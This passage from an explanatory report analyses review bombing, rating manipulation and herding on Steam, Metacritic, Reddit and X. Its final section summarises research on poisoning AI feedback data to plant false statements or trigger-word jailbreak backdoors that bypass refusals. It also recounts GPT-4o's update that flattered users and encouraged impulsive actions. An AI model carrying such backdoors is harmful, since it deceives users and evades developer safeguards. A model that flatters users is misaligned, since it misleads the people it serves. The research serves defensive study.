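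Valve found that the number of players had also risen, which doesn't always happen in a review bomb, and that most of the reviews looked like ordinary ones from new or returning players. Some people might have valued the game more because it now preserved a view of the undamaged cathedral, and others might just have felt grateful to Ubisoft. Valve couldn't decide whether the surge was off-topic and left the reviews in, noting that they had raised the overall score only from 59.7% to 61%.

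Valve could leave the question open because the answer made so little difference. According to the post, a game rated "Mixed" gets a boost in the shop's rankings over 500% larger than a game just below the 40% line, although the boost is small relative to other factors. The boost is nearly the same for all games rated "Mixed" or better. A change of 1.3 points would therefore barely affect a game at 60%, but a drop of that size would remove most of the boost for a game at 41%.

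### Scores by language, and a badge for reviewing

Steam's separate review scores for each language, introduced in 2025, can confine a review bomb to one group of customers. PCGamesN's *Valve changes how Steam's user reviews work, seemingly to counter review bombing* gives the example of *Baldur's Gate 3*, which players, most of them Chinese, attacked after *Black Myth: Wukong* lost a game-of-the-year award to *Astro Bot*. *Astro Bot* wasn't on Steam, so they targeted a game by the studio whose head had announced the result.

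Suppose a game gets 800 reviews a month in English and 200 in Chinese, 90% of them positive in both languages, and 400 negative reviews in Chinese arrive at once. A combined score would fall from 90% to 64%. With separate scores, English speakers still see 90%, but Chinese speakers see 30%. The rule protects most shoppers, but it increases the drop from 26 points to 60 for Chinese speakers, including those who took no part.

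In February 2026 Valve began testing an option to attach a computer's specifications to a Steam review, as 80 Level's *Players Can Soon Add PC Hardware Details To Steam Reviews* (2026) reported. The option doesn't change the score, but it could help staff and shoppers judge whether a sudden run of performance complaints comes from one kind of hardware.

Later that year Valve itself appears to have set off a burst of reviews. Nominations for the annual Steam Awards opened on 23 November 2026, and players could advance a collectable badge by reviewing a game they had nominated. Hashimoto (2026), in *「Steamアワード」の影響で、インディーゲームのレビュー数が激増しているとの分析。“限定バッジ狙い”でこぞって投稿*, reported an analysis by Steam Indie XP that found indie games were receiving six times their usual number of reviews. 2game.info's *Steamの19本で好評率が20ポイント以上の上昇 アワード推薦と同じ時期* (2026) compared popular games' reviews from 24 and 25 November with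 those from the previous fortnight. The positive share rose by at least 20 points in 19 games and fell by that much in none. *VRChat* went from 53% to 81%, and *Helldivers 2* from 23% to 81%.

The site warned that daily counts can't show why people wrote their reviews, and that sales or updates may have contributed. Opinion of *Helldivers 2* was also improving before nominations opened, with 43% of reviews positive on 22 November. But the game had 83 positive and 111 negative reviews that day, and 649 positive and 126 negative two days later. The number of negative reviews changed little while the number of positive ones rose nearly eightfold, which is what one would expect if Valve had rewarded people for praising their favourites.

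These reviewers probably wanted a badge and had no plan to change a score, so they don't fit the definition of coordinated feedback, but their reviews affect the score in the same way. If *Helldivers 2* had kept up the pace of 24 November for the week of nominations, its 30-day score would have risen from 23% to roughly 56%. With equal weight for each day, the score would have risen only to about 37%. This episode suggests why Valve forbids developers to offer players rewards for reviews.

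### Waiting periods

In July 2020, in response to the fight over *The Last of Us Part II*, Metacritic stopped accepting user reviews of a game until 36 hours after its release, and showed a message asking people to spend time playing first. A Metacritic spokesperson gave the 36-hour figure in a statement quoted in GameSpot's *Metacritic Will Delay User Reviews For Games*. Press Start's *Metacritic Has Changed Its User Review System After The Last Of Us* (2020) estimated 24 to 48 hours, which may be why some accounts say 48.

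The opening times fit that figure only if the delay was counted from different points for different games. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Metacritic now delays user reviews* (2020), reviews of *Ghost of Tsushima* opened at noon Pacific time on 18 July, exactly 36 hours after the start of its release day. *Superliminal* came out on 7 July and its reviews opened at noon on 9 July, 36 hours after the end of its release day, so some games may have waited longer than others.

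The 36-hour wait blocks reviews from people who haven't had time to play, but people who don't own the game can still post once the wait ends. *The Last of Us Part II* takes 25 to 30 hours to finish, and it had more than 5,000 user reviews half a day after release, as Kotaku Australia reported. Even 36 hours is barely enough to finish a game that long without sleeping.

The 36-hour delay would also have ended while the campaign against that game was still at its height. Even if it had blocked 15,000 ratings of 0, assuming the early pace continued, and none of those people had come back later, the user score in July would have been about 6.3 instead of 5.5.

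The lifetime average did more to hold the score down. Gamepressure tracked the score of *The Last of Us 2* as it rose from 3.9, with about 50,000 ratings, to 4.9 with 100,000 and then 5.5 with 125,000. For the mean to rise that much, the second 50,000 ratings must have averaged about 5.9 and the next 25,000 nearly 8, far above the published score.

Amazon used a longer wait for its fantasy series *The Rings of Power* in September 2022, holding each review for 72 hours while it checked whether the review was genuine. This gave staff time to act before the score moved, whereas Valve's staff begin work after the surge has started. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, uses something close to the lock that Valve rejected. When a business gets into the news and people who have never been there start reviewing it, Yelp puts an alert on the business's page and can temporarily stop accepting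 reviews.

Locking a restaurant's reviews for a few weeks does little harm if it already has years of them, because diners can learn nearly as much from the older ones. A delay at launch is more harmful, because the item has no older feedback and many people are deciding whether to buy it. If a game's servers fail on its first evening, buyers can't learn about it from Metacritic's user reviews until the second day.

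### Proof of purchase and proof of play

Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects film reviews, changed its rules twice in 2019. In February, while people were using its page for *Captain Marvel* to attack the film before its release, the site stopped accepting comments on unreleased films and stopped showing the percentage of users who wanted to see them. This excluded almost no honest information about quality, because hardly anyone had seen the films. In May it introduced a separate audience score based on ratings from people whose ticket purchases it could verify, at first through its sister company Fandango. People who had paid cash at the cinema could still leave unverified ratings.

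As on Steam, proof of purchase doesn't stop angry customers, and it does little for free games such as *War Thunder*.

Some critics want Steam to require more playing time as well. They cite *Highguard*, an online game that received many negative reviews when it launched in 2026. PCGamesN's *Highguard's rocky release proves that Steam reviews aren't fit for purpose* counted only reviewers who had played for more than five hours on the opening day and found that 78% were positive, rising to 85% over the first week. The article concluded that the game was good and Steam's system was not fit for purpose.

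This filter inflates scores because people who dislike a game tend to stop playing it. Suppose 1,000 people try a game and half of them like it. If 80% of those who like it play for five hours but only 20% of the others do, a five-hour rule leaves 400 favourable reviewers and 100 unfavourable ones, for a score of 80%, even though half the players disliked the game. The rule would have excluded attackers who barely played *Highguard* from its score, but also customers who gave it a fair try and were bored after an hour, and we can't tell from the 78% how many there were of each.

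### Community Notes and agreement across viewpoints

The rules described so far restrict when people can rate or who can rate. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, instead depends on whether a note's supporters usually disagree with one another. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note stays hidden from the public until people with different viewpoints support it, and this requirement acts as a very high update threshold.

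X publishes the scoring method. Its basic model predicts the rating that user u will give note n, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a constant for all ratings, and i_u is higher for users who rate generously. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n describe where the user and the note stand on the main division among raters. The software infers these numbers from who agrees with whom, without data on anyone's politics. The remaining term, i_n, is the part of a note's support that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains. A note normally needs an i_n of at least 0.40 to appear.

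The software chooses the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on i_n as on the viewpoint factors, so the model attributes support to shared viewpoint whenever possible.

In a simplified case, there are two camps, with viewpoint factors of +1 and −1, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone. If only the first camp rates a note and all its members find it helpful, i_n and f_n must together account for the remaining 0.7. Because of the penalties, i_n is only about a sixth of that, or 0.12, and ten thousand more supporters from the same camp would not raise it.

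If 100 people in each camp rate the note, and everyone in the first camp but only half of the second finds it helpful, the average ratings are 1 and 0.5. The model fits both averages with an i_n of 0.45, and the note appears. When everyone in the first camp finds the note helpful, at least 40% of the second camp must also find it helpful for it to appear.

This blocks the ordinary review bomb, in which one side wins by turning up in large numbers, but it makes suppressing a note easier than promoting one. In the same example, 26 more people with an established record in the second camp could rate the note unhelpful. Support in that camp would then fall below 40% and the note would disappear, even though the saboteurs made up less than 12% of all its raters. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong et al., 2025) similarly found, using simulated raters, that a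 minority of 5 to 20% could suppress the helpful notes it targeted. The algorithm also hid a substantial share of helpful notes without any attack.

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research organisation, examined 1.76 million of the volunteers' notes from January 2021 to March 2025 and reported that more than 90% never reached the public. Many were presumably poor or unnecessary, so the figure doesn't measure how much honest feedback was lost, but it does show how rarely the evidence for a note meets the threshold. The institute also found that the average delay before a note appeared fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. That would be quick enough for a game's lifetime score, but it is too slow for a post on X, because most of the people who will ever see the post have seen it by then.

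## Field experiments on early votes, and studies of brigading

The decay calculations for different memory lengths assumed that honest people rate an item the same way whatever score they see. If they instead move their ratings toward the displayed score, they prolong the effect of a burst of coordinated feedback, even though they had no part in it. If they think the score is unfair and vote against it, the effect fades sooner than the formulas predict. Experiments on live websites have found both reactions.

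### One planted vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), on a news site where readers vote on one another's comments. It covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News, and the researchers couldn't name the site for legal reasons. They picked some comments at random and gave each an up-vote or a down-vote as soon as it appeared. The other 95,290, a figure from Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, got no vote from the researchers and served as a comparison.

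A planted up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to up-vote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. Planted down-votes attracted further down-votes but also extra up-votes, and *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* notes that the final scores did not differ significantly from those of untouched comments. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some users corrected the negative rating while others followed it. The researchers found little sign that planted votes drew in a different kind of voter, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion.

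On Reddit, down-votes did lasting damage to scores. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports two experiments run there from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, one program chose the newest post on the site and another chose a new comment on a post that was gaining popularity. Each then randomly added an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote.

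| Experiment | Items | One up-vote changed the final score by | One down-vote changed it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed news site | 101,281 | +25% | no significant change |
| Reddit posts | 93,019 | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit comments | 96,486 | no significant change | −37% |

The most likely reason for the different reactions to down-votes is that the sites ordered comments differently. The unnamed site listed them by age, so readers could still see a comment with a planted down-vote and correct its score. Reddit ranks comments by votes and by default shows only the top 200 on a post, so one early down-vote can push a comment out of sight, where readers can't correct its score.

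The 37% figure is less reliable than the others. Glenski and Weninger report that each treatment was equally likely, which should have produced three groups of about 32,000 comments. Instead, the groups had 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952. Groups this uneven would almost never arise by chance, so either the treatments were not equally likely or the program lost some comments, perhaps not at random.

The groups of posts were about as even as chance would make them. According to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, up-voted posts finished with an average of just over 32 points, about three more than untouched posts, so one planted vote led to about three more from other people. Few posts finish near that average. Most score 2 or less, while a handful score far higher, and an up-vote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. Planting the vote on a post an hour later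 instead of immediately made little difference, but votes on comments lost much of their effect within half an hour to an hour.

An organised group would cast many votes, and few people would vote against it. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), an earlier report on the post experiment, predicted that several planted votes would strengthen the herding, and put the share of Reddit's daily visitors who vote at about 0.25%. *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting* (Carman, Koerber and colleagues, 2018) studied the same kind of manipulation. In a test reported by Vice, researchers using fake accounts easily got posts onto the front page of a specialist Reddit community. They had less success in a busier one, but could still cut a post's score there by more than half. SiliconANGLE (2016) described a test by journalists who had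 bought accounts. Informal tests like these are good evidence that a few accounts can move a post, but without randomly chosen comparison posts they can't separate the planted votes from the honest ones that followed. If *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025) is right that people still follow popular choices when they interact with bots, fake voters don't need to pass as human to have an influence.

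### A music chart turned upside down

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested a much larger manipulation than a single vote in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). Visitors to their website could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked, and they saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. After a while, in two separate copies of this market, the researchers swapped the download counts of the most and least popular songs, then the second most and second least popular, and so on for all 24 pairs. The most popular song moved to the bottom of the list, and the least popular moved to the top.

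The false chart partly came true, since the promoted songs got more downloads than they would have earned on merit. But the very best songs recovered in the long run. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall, a harm that a displacement figure doesn't measure.

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data and found that the recovery was still under way when the experiment stopped. Among the second half of visitors after the swap, the formerly top song beat the formerly bottom song by 75 downloads to 74 in one copy of the market and by 99 to 58 in the other. The formerly top song still had the lower total in one copy, because the total included downloads from when the false chart had most influence.

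*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) analyzed the choices of 14,000 visitors to the original music market and found that a song's popularity made people more likely to listen to it, but no more likely to download it once they had listened. This fits the Reddit results, where position on the page seems to have mattered more than deference to the vote score.

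Van de Rijt also worked out when a false lead can last. Suppose only 15% of people would choose option A if left to themselves, but 95% of the early choosers happen to pick it. If the next group, of equal size, goes halfway between its own taste and the crowd's, 55% choose A. The running total drops to 75%, the following group sees a weaker signal, and A eventually loses its lead. A would keep its 95% share only if at least 95% of newcomers chose it.

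Van de Rijt asked 5,068 people to choose between seven pairs of options, such as two wallpapers or two pieces of music. The less popular option in each pair started with 100 to 138 fictitious votes and its rival with 7 to 9, which gave it about 93% of the votes. Roughly half of the first 100 people chose the falsely popular option, compared with 31 to 41% of people who saw no counts. The counts had moved people's choices about a quarter of the way from their own preferences towards the displayed share. This was far too little to sustain the lead, and the option people preferred without counts eventually won in all seven pairs.

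In another version, each participant saw only what two randomly chosen predecessors had picked, and if both had picked the same option, the computer made that choice for the participant. The worse option stayed ahead in two of the seven cases. A site that hides low-ranked items resembles this version more than the first, so a burst of down-votes that hides an item may do more lasting harm than a much larger burst that only lowers its score.

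### When Steam stopped showing reviewers the average

Until 31 October 2019, Steam players had to visit a game's shop page to review it, and they saw its average score there. Steam then added a review box to players' game libraries, where the average did not appear, though shoppers still saw it. Di Lizia (2024), in *Social Influence in Online Reviews*, used this change to estimate how much the average had been influencing reviewers. The data were 6.4 million English reviews of 249 popular games, all by people who had posted both before and after the change.

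Reviews tend to agree with a game's average score even if reviewers don't see it, because a good game pleases most people. Di Lizia therefore measured how much this agreement weakened when the average was hidden. Before the change, a 10-point rise in a game's average went with a 5.4-point rise in the chance that the next review would be positive. Afterwards, it went with a rise of only 2.8 points. The difference, which is 2.7 points when calculated from the unrounded figures, is the estimated effect of seeing the score.

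Nearly all of the effect came from low scores. Hiding the average raised the chance of a positive review by 13 percentage points for games rated 60 to 70%, but by only 2 for games rated above 80%. Reviewers were harsher when they saw a low average but no kinder when they saw a high one, the reverse of what happened on the unnamed news site. Low scores most influenced people who had written few reviews or had played the game for less time than other reviewers.

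Because some errors run in the opposite direction, I am not wary of treating the 2.7 points as pure copying.

The new box also made reviewing easier, and Valve said the number of daily reviews had tripled. If the box prompted contented players who would not otherwise have written a review, their praise would raise the rating of a game at 65% much more than one at 95%, which has little room to rise. Di Lizia followed the same people before and after the box appeared and found no extra surge of reviews for low-rated games, but these people may still have begun to review games they only mildly liked, which would make the estimate too high. Some reviewers also kept looking up the average, which would make the estimate too low.

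Di Lizia also estimated that shoppers value one extra point of rating as much as a $2.50 price cut. Ten points would then be worth $25, more than many games cost, so the exact figure is hard to believe. The estimate still suggests that scores affect sales, although Valve says it has seen no such link for review bombs.

### How copying changes the decay

A small addition to the exponential average takes account of copying. Suppose an attack has ended and left the score d points too low. Honest raters who see that score now rate the item hd points lower than they otherwise would, where h is the strength of copying. The next day the score keeps λd of the old displacement and takes in (1 − λ)hd of new displacement from honest people, so

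displacement tomorrow = [λ + (1 − λ)h] × displacement today

When h = 0, this reduces to plain decay. Di Lizia's estimate corresponds to an h of about 0.27, close to the quarter in van de Rijt's experiment. At that value, an average with a 30-day half-life takes 41 days to lose half its displacement. The total distortion after the attack is roughly two fifths greater than with h = 0, and a longer memory does not reduce this proportional increase. If h reaches 1, the displacement never fades, which is van de Rijt's condition for a lasting false lead.

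A sliding window recovers gradually, rather than all at once, if honest reviewers copy the recent score. For the invented game that fell from 80% to 53%, copying with h = 0.27 lowers the honest reviews from that month too, and these stay in the window after the hostile ones have left. The score returns to about 72% after a month and 79% after two. A lifetime average also recovers more slowly. Its displacement shrinks by 40% between day 1,000 and day 2,000, instead of by half.

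Where people push back, h is negative. When h is −0.27, the 30-day half-life shrinks to 24 days, so the plain calculation overstates the damage. On a site that simply adds up votes, a planted down-vote would permanently lower a comment's score if nobody reacted, but Muchnik and colleagues found that readers' extra up-votes offset it. The defenders of *The Last of Us Part II* pushed back in a more organised way. An operator can't assume either reaction and would have to measure it on their own site, ideally by planting a few votes at random.

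### Brigades, and the people who stay

The formula also assumes that the same public keeps voting after the attack. Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) found in *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* that this may not be true after a brigade. They searched 40 months of Reddit comments, from 2014 to 2017, for cases where a post in one community linked to a post in another and people followed the link to comment. In one example, a member of a conspiracy forum called the users of a documentary forum brainwashed for rejecting a theory about the 11 September 2001 attacks, and several other members went there to post angry comments.

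Some of those people might have turned up anyway, so the researchers paired each linked post with a similar one from the same community that had no link. After the link appeared, comments by members of the linking community rose 8.8-fold on the linked posts and 1.6-fold on the others. The researchers counted any link that produced more than a 1.6-fold rise as a mobilisation, which gave 22,075 cases out of 137,113 links. A program classed 1,809 of these as hostile, based on the wording of the post. Its labels matched those of human judges only 80% of the time, so the hostile group probably includes some harmless cases and omits some real attacks.

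Fewer than 1% of communities started 74% of these attacks. Some concentration was inevitable, because 1,809 attacks spread over 36,000 communities would leave about 95% of communities with none even if no community had started more than one. Stronger evidence of concentration is that fewer than 0.1% of communities, at most 36, started 38% of the attacks, an average of about 19 each. Attackers and targets usually discussed similar subjects from opposing points of view.

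The people who posted the hostile links were about 10% more active in their community than comparable members. Those who followed the links were less involved, having made 17% of their recent comments in their home community, compared with 30% for similar members who did not follow them. They had also used more angry words. A few committed members can therefore direct many more casual ones, and blocking the casual ones afterwards would leave the instigators free to find others.

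Moderators removed about 20% of comments on the attacked posts and under 1% on the comparison posts. Over the following month, the attackers became more active in the community they had attacked, while its defenders became less active there. Kumar and colleagues call this colonisation. If the attackers also vote, a score based mainly on recent votes will lose the effect of the original burst and then settle at a level that reflects the new mix of voters. But Kumar and colleagues counted comments, not votes, and followed people for only 30 days.

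Defenders stayed more active where they had argued directly and angrily with the attackers. This might mean that fighting back helps, or that people who already care most about a community both argue more and stay longer. An angry argument could also lift the post that the attackers wanted to bury, because Reddit's r/popular feed probably ranked posts partly by their rate of comments, along with age and votes, according to *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025).

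Because these attacks start with a link, a site can act before the votes arrive. Glenski and Weninger describe a type of link that Reddit encouraged, which let visitors from another community read a discussion but not take part. Kumar and colleagues built a program that uses the post, its author and the two communities to predict whether a link will mobilise people. Given one link that mobilised people and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly 76% of the time. That might be good enough to alert a moderator, though the program predicts both friendly and hostile visits.

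### Hiding the score at first

If people copy the score, a site can hide it until they have voted or until the item has a reasonable number of votes. Glenski and Weninger cite a comparison of two platforms by Fang Wu and Bernardo Huberman. Opinions became either neutral or increasingly extreme on the platform where users saw earlier ratings before giving their own, while ratings followed regular patterns on the one where they didn't. The platforms may have differed in other ways, but Di Lizia's results on Steam are consistent with this comparison.

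Steam can hide the average from reviewers and still show it to shoppers. A discussion site can't do this so easily, because the same people read and vote. If it hid scores, its first readers would have no guide to what is worth reading. Van de Rijt suggests that early visitors to the music market also lacked a guide, and that many missed the best songs because they could try only a few of the 48.

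Hiding the number also does little if the site still sorts by it. Readers would keep seeing the promoted items first, and on Reddit planted votes seem to have had most of their effect this way. The site would have to shuffle the order too. In an experiment by Kristina Lerman and Tad Hogg, which Glenski and Weninger summarise, random order produced the least biased ratings but showed people a lot of uninteresting material.

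Hiding scores also prevents readers from correcting them. On the unnamed news site, it would probably have prevented the 25% gain from a planted up-vote, but also the sympathetic votes that counteracted a planted down-vote. The length of the hidden period matters too. Hiding scores for an hour might protect Reddit comments, on which late votes had little effect, but not posts, on which a vote an hour after publication worked about as well as an immediate one.

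Hiding an item's score for an initial period does not protect established items, which were the targets in most of the Steam episodes that Ribeiro studied. To reduce copying in those cases, a site would have to hide the score from raters permanently, as Steam's review box does by default.

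## Attack experiments on AI systems that learn from feedback

A review changes a game's score soon after someone posts it, but a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer has no effect until the developer next trains the model. It can then affect the answers that every user gets. Researchers have tested how far a group, or even one person, could steer a model this way. They worked mostly with small models or simulated copies of real systems, so their results suggest what attackers could do but don't show whether anyone has done it.

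### From a thumbs-up to a new model

Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. People's judgements usually enter at the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, describe the standard version. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses these preference pairs to train a second program, the reward model, which gives every answer a number r. The training aims to make the numbers predict people's choices:

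probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal rewards mean even odds, and a lead of two points gives A an 88% chance. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Roughly speaking, it maximises

reward − β × drift

Drift is how far the new model's word probabilities are from those of the starting model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The constant β sets the penalty for drift, so a high β keeps the new model closer to the starting one.

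Some newer methods do not use a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single answers marked good or bad, such as by a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Both methods still compare the model with its original version during training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in about a year, or one every ten weeks on average. If each update learned only from ratings collected since the last one, attackers who doubled the number of ratings for one weekend would supply just under 3% of the batch. Training in batches therefore dilutes a short burst, but it also delays the response to honest complaints by up to ten weeks.

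User ratings are also only one of several reward signals. Others measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets. Before release, the new model must pass automated tests, hands-on testing by staff, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users. These checks act as an update threshold because OpenAI can withhold a model that fails them, whatever it learned from ratings.

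### An update that went wrong without an attack

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new reward signal based on ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because the update changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data, OpenAI's account can't establish how much the ratings contributed.

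The release checks didn't stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went with the favourable results. Those results came partly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem, and a trial that measures approval can't easily detect excessive flattery.

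OpenAI realised by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model had been in general use for about four days, in a product with 500 million weekly users. Restoring the old version removed everything the model had learned in the update.

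Updating less often would not have removed the bias, because users favour agreeable answers every day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added that it would block releases over behavioural problems even when trial users liked the model, and that it might let volunteers test some updates first.

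### Planting false statements with up-votes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one ordinary user could deliberately change a model through feedback, as millions of users had done to GPT-4o by accident. Their attacker can write prompts and rate answers but can't edit the answers or directly change the training data. The attacker therefore words a prompt so that the model makes a chosen false statement about half the time, and gives that statement a thumbs-up when it appears. The rate matters because the attacker can't reward a statement the model never makes, and rewarding one it always makes changes the model little.

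The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and checked the results on another of similar size. They used KTO to train it on 200 hostile ratings and 1,800 ratings from a public dataset, which stood in for honest users' feedback. They then asked the trained model questions without the attacker's special wording.

| What the attacker planted | Chose it in two-option questions, before | After 200 hostile ratings | Produced it in free answers |
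|---|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal, the "wag" | 5% | 51–65% | Almost never |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Almost never |
| Insecure computer code | not reported | 53% | 60% |

The two-option figures make the attack look stronger than it was. A model choosing at random would pick the planted option half the time, so 51% may mean only that the model no longer distinguished the true statement from the false one. The 81% for false news is better evidence that the model had come to favour the false statement.

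When the model answered freely, which is closer to how people use chatbots, it went back to its original answers for the two kinds of false fact even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were hostile. With 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time. The attack worked much better for insecure code, probably because the model could already write both the safe and the unsafe version. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily push a model towards something it already does than teach it something new. OpenAI's experience fits this, since a chatbot can become more flattering without learning any facts.

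Hillel and colleagues also tested whether ordinary ratings would dilute the attack. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without an attack. In an average score, a 1% hostile share can move the result by at most one point on a 100-point scale. They explain that the hostile ratings all push the model in the same direction on one subject, while most ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so don't counteract them.

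The attack was much weaker under DPO than under KTO. Hillel and colleagues report only 11% for two-option questions and 5% for free answers under DPO, although they call the effects of the two methods comparable. Because the training method made such a large difference, it is risky to assume that the attack would work on whatever method a company uses.

The researchers did not train a large commercial model either. When they prompted GPT-5 in this way, it produced the planted statement 43% of the time. The first step of the attack therefore works on a far stronger model, but nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the company's filters would discard such ratings before training. Hostile ratings would probably also make up a much smaller share of the total than in the experiments. One person could submit 200 ratings in a day or two, but that would be far less than 1% of the ratings from hundreds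 of millions of users.

### Poisoned preference data

Rando and Tramèr studied an attacker with more access, a hired annotator who writes prompts and chooses between the model's answers. The annotator tries to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger word. To do this, the annotator adds the trigger word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. If the attack succeeds, anyone who knows the trigger word can get the finished model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

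Corrupting the reward model took little poisoned data. Without poisoning, a reward model based on Llama 2 gave the safer answer the higher score in 73% of cases. When the researchers reversed the labels on 212 comparisons, 0.5% of the data, that share fell to about 43% on prompts with the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't drop, so a standard accuracy test would have missed the attack.

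Corrupting the language model took about ten times as many hostile comparisons as corrupting the reward model. The backdoor appeared in the final model only when around 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100, were hostile. One reason is that the attacker can't supply harmful answers or reward them directly during reinforcement learning, when the model writes its own answers and the reward model judges them. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates hostile labels because it has to tolerate disagreement among honest annotators.

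An attack limited to one topic, murder, succeeded with only 3% of the data poisoned, though it did not carry over well to other harmful topics. This is discouraging for defenders because real campaigns usually concern one subject. A 3% attack on all topics also succeeded when the researchers ran the reinforcement learning stage twice over the same prompts, but it was less effective than a 5% attack run once. Since the double run exposed the model to more poisoned prompts in total, they concluded that the share of poisoned prompts mattered more than the total number.

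DPO removes the handover between two models that made this attack difficult, but later experiments with DPO have had mixed results. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tested four models that take both images and text. Poisoning 2% of the preference data with image changes too small for people to see produced a high attack success rate, and the models kept most of their general abilities. Larger models were not consistently harder to attack.

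*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs and got a weaker result. After training, two models preferred the attacker's answer in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%, but the attack had only limited success on new prompts. This may be because DPO teaches a model to rank one answer above another, which doesn't necessarily make it likely to write either. If so, checking only what a model prefers would overestimate the damage, while checking only a few of its answers might miss a preference that later training could bring out.

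Developers can also avoid ratings for some tasks. In one method, group relative policy optimisation, a model writes several answers to the same question and a fixed rule scores them, for instance by checking the result of a calculation. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this method has no preference labels for attackers to corrupt. But no fixed rule can judge whether a reply to a grieving person was tactful, and a model trained only on rules would not learn from users' complaints about tactless replies.

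Another defence is to train the model further on clean preferences. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the examples used to teach a small model step-by-step reasoning, then gave the model two rounds of DPO on 10,000 clean mathematical examples. The attack became less successful but still worked more than half the time, and the model became worse at legitimate reasoning.

### Does a large stock of old data dilute an attack?

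Adding 600 hostile reviews to 300,000 existing ones barely moves a lifetime average rating. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether similar dilution protects language models, which can be trained on billions of documents. The joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute examined pretraining documents and fine-tuning examples rather than user ratings.

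The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more text, with the largest receiving over twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, while 100 documents were not enough for any model. The 250 documents made up about one part in 600,000 of the largest model's training text.

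The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, a few of which taught it to switch to German after a trigger. In each case, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the attack work more than 80% of the time. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Here n is the total number of examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, if the data grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attacker has to add only about five poisoned examples to get the same success rate. Shifting an average score by the same amount would require a hundredfold increase in poisoned examples. The fit is rough, and different data or permitted functions could have produced a different equation.

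The difference arises because every rating shifts a single average, while a model can learn separate responses to separate prompts. Ordinary documents never contain the secret trigger, so the model cannot learn from them how to respond to it. Ratings from honest users would offer more protection against a campaign to change what a chatbot says about a famous politician, because many of them would rate answers on the same subject. As with XiaoIce's database, honest ratings should dilute an attack only to the extent that they cover the attackers' subject.

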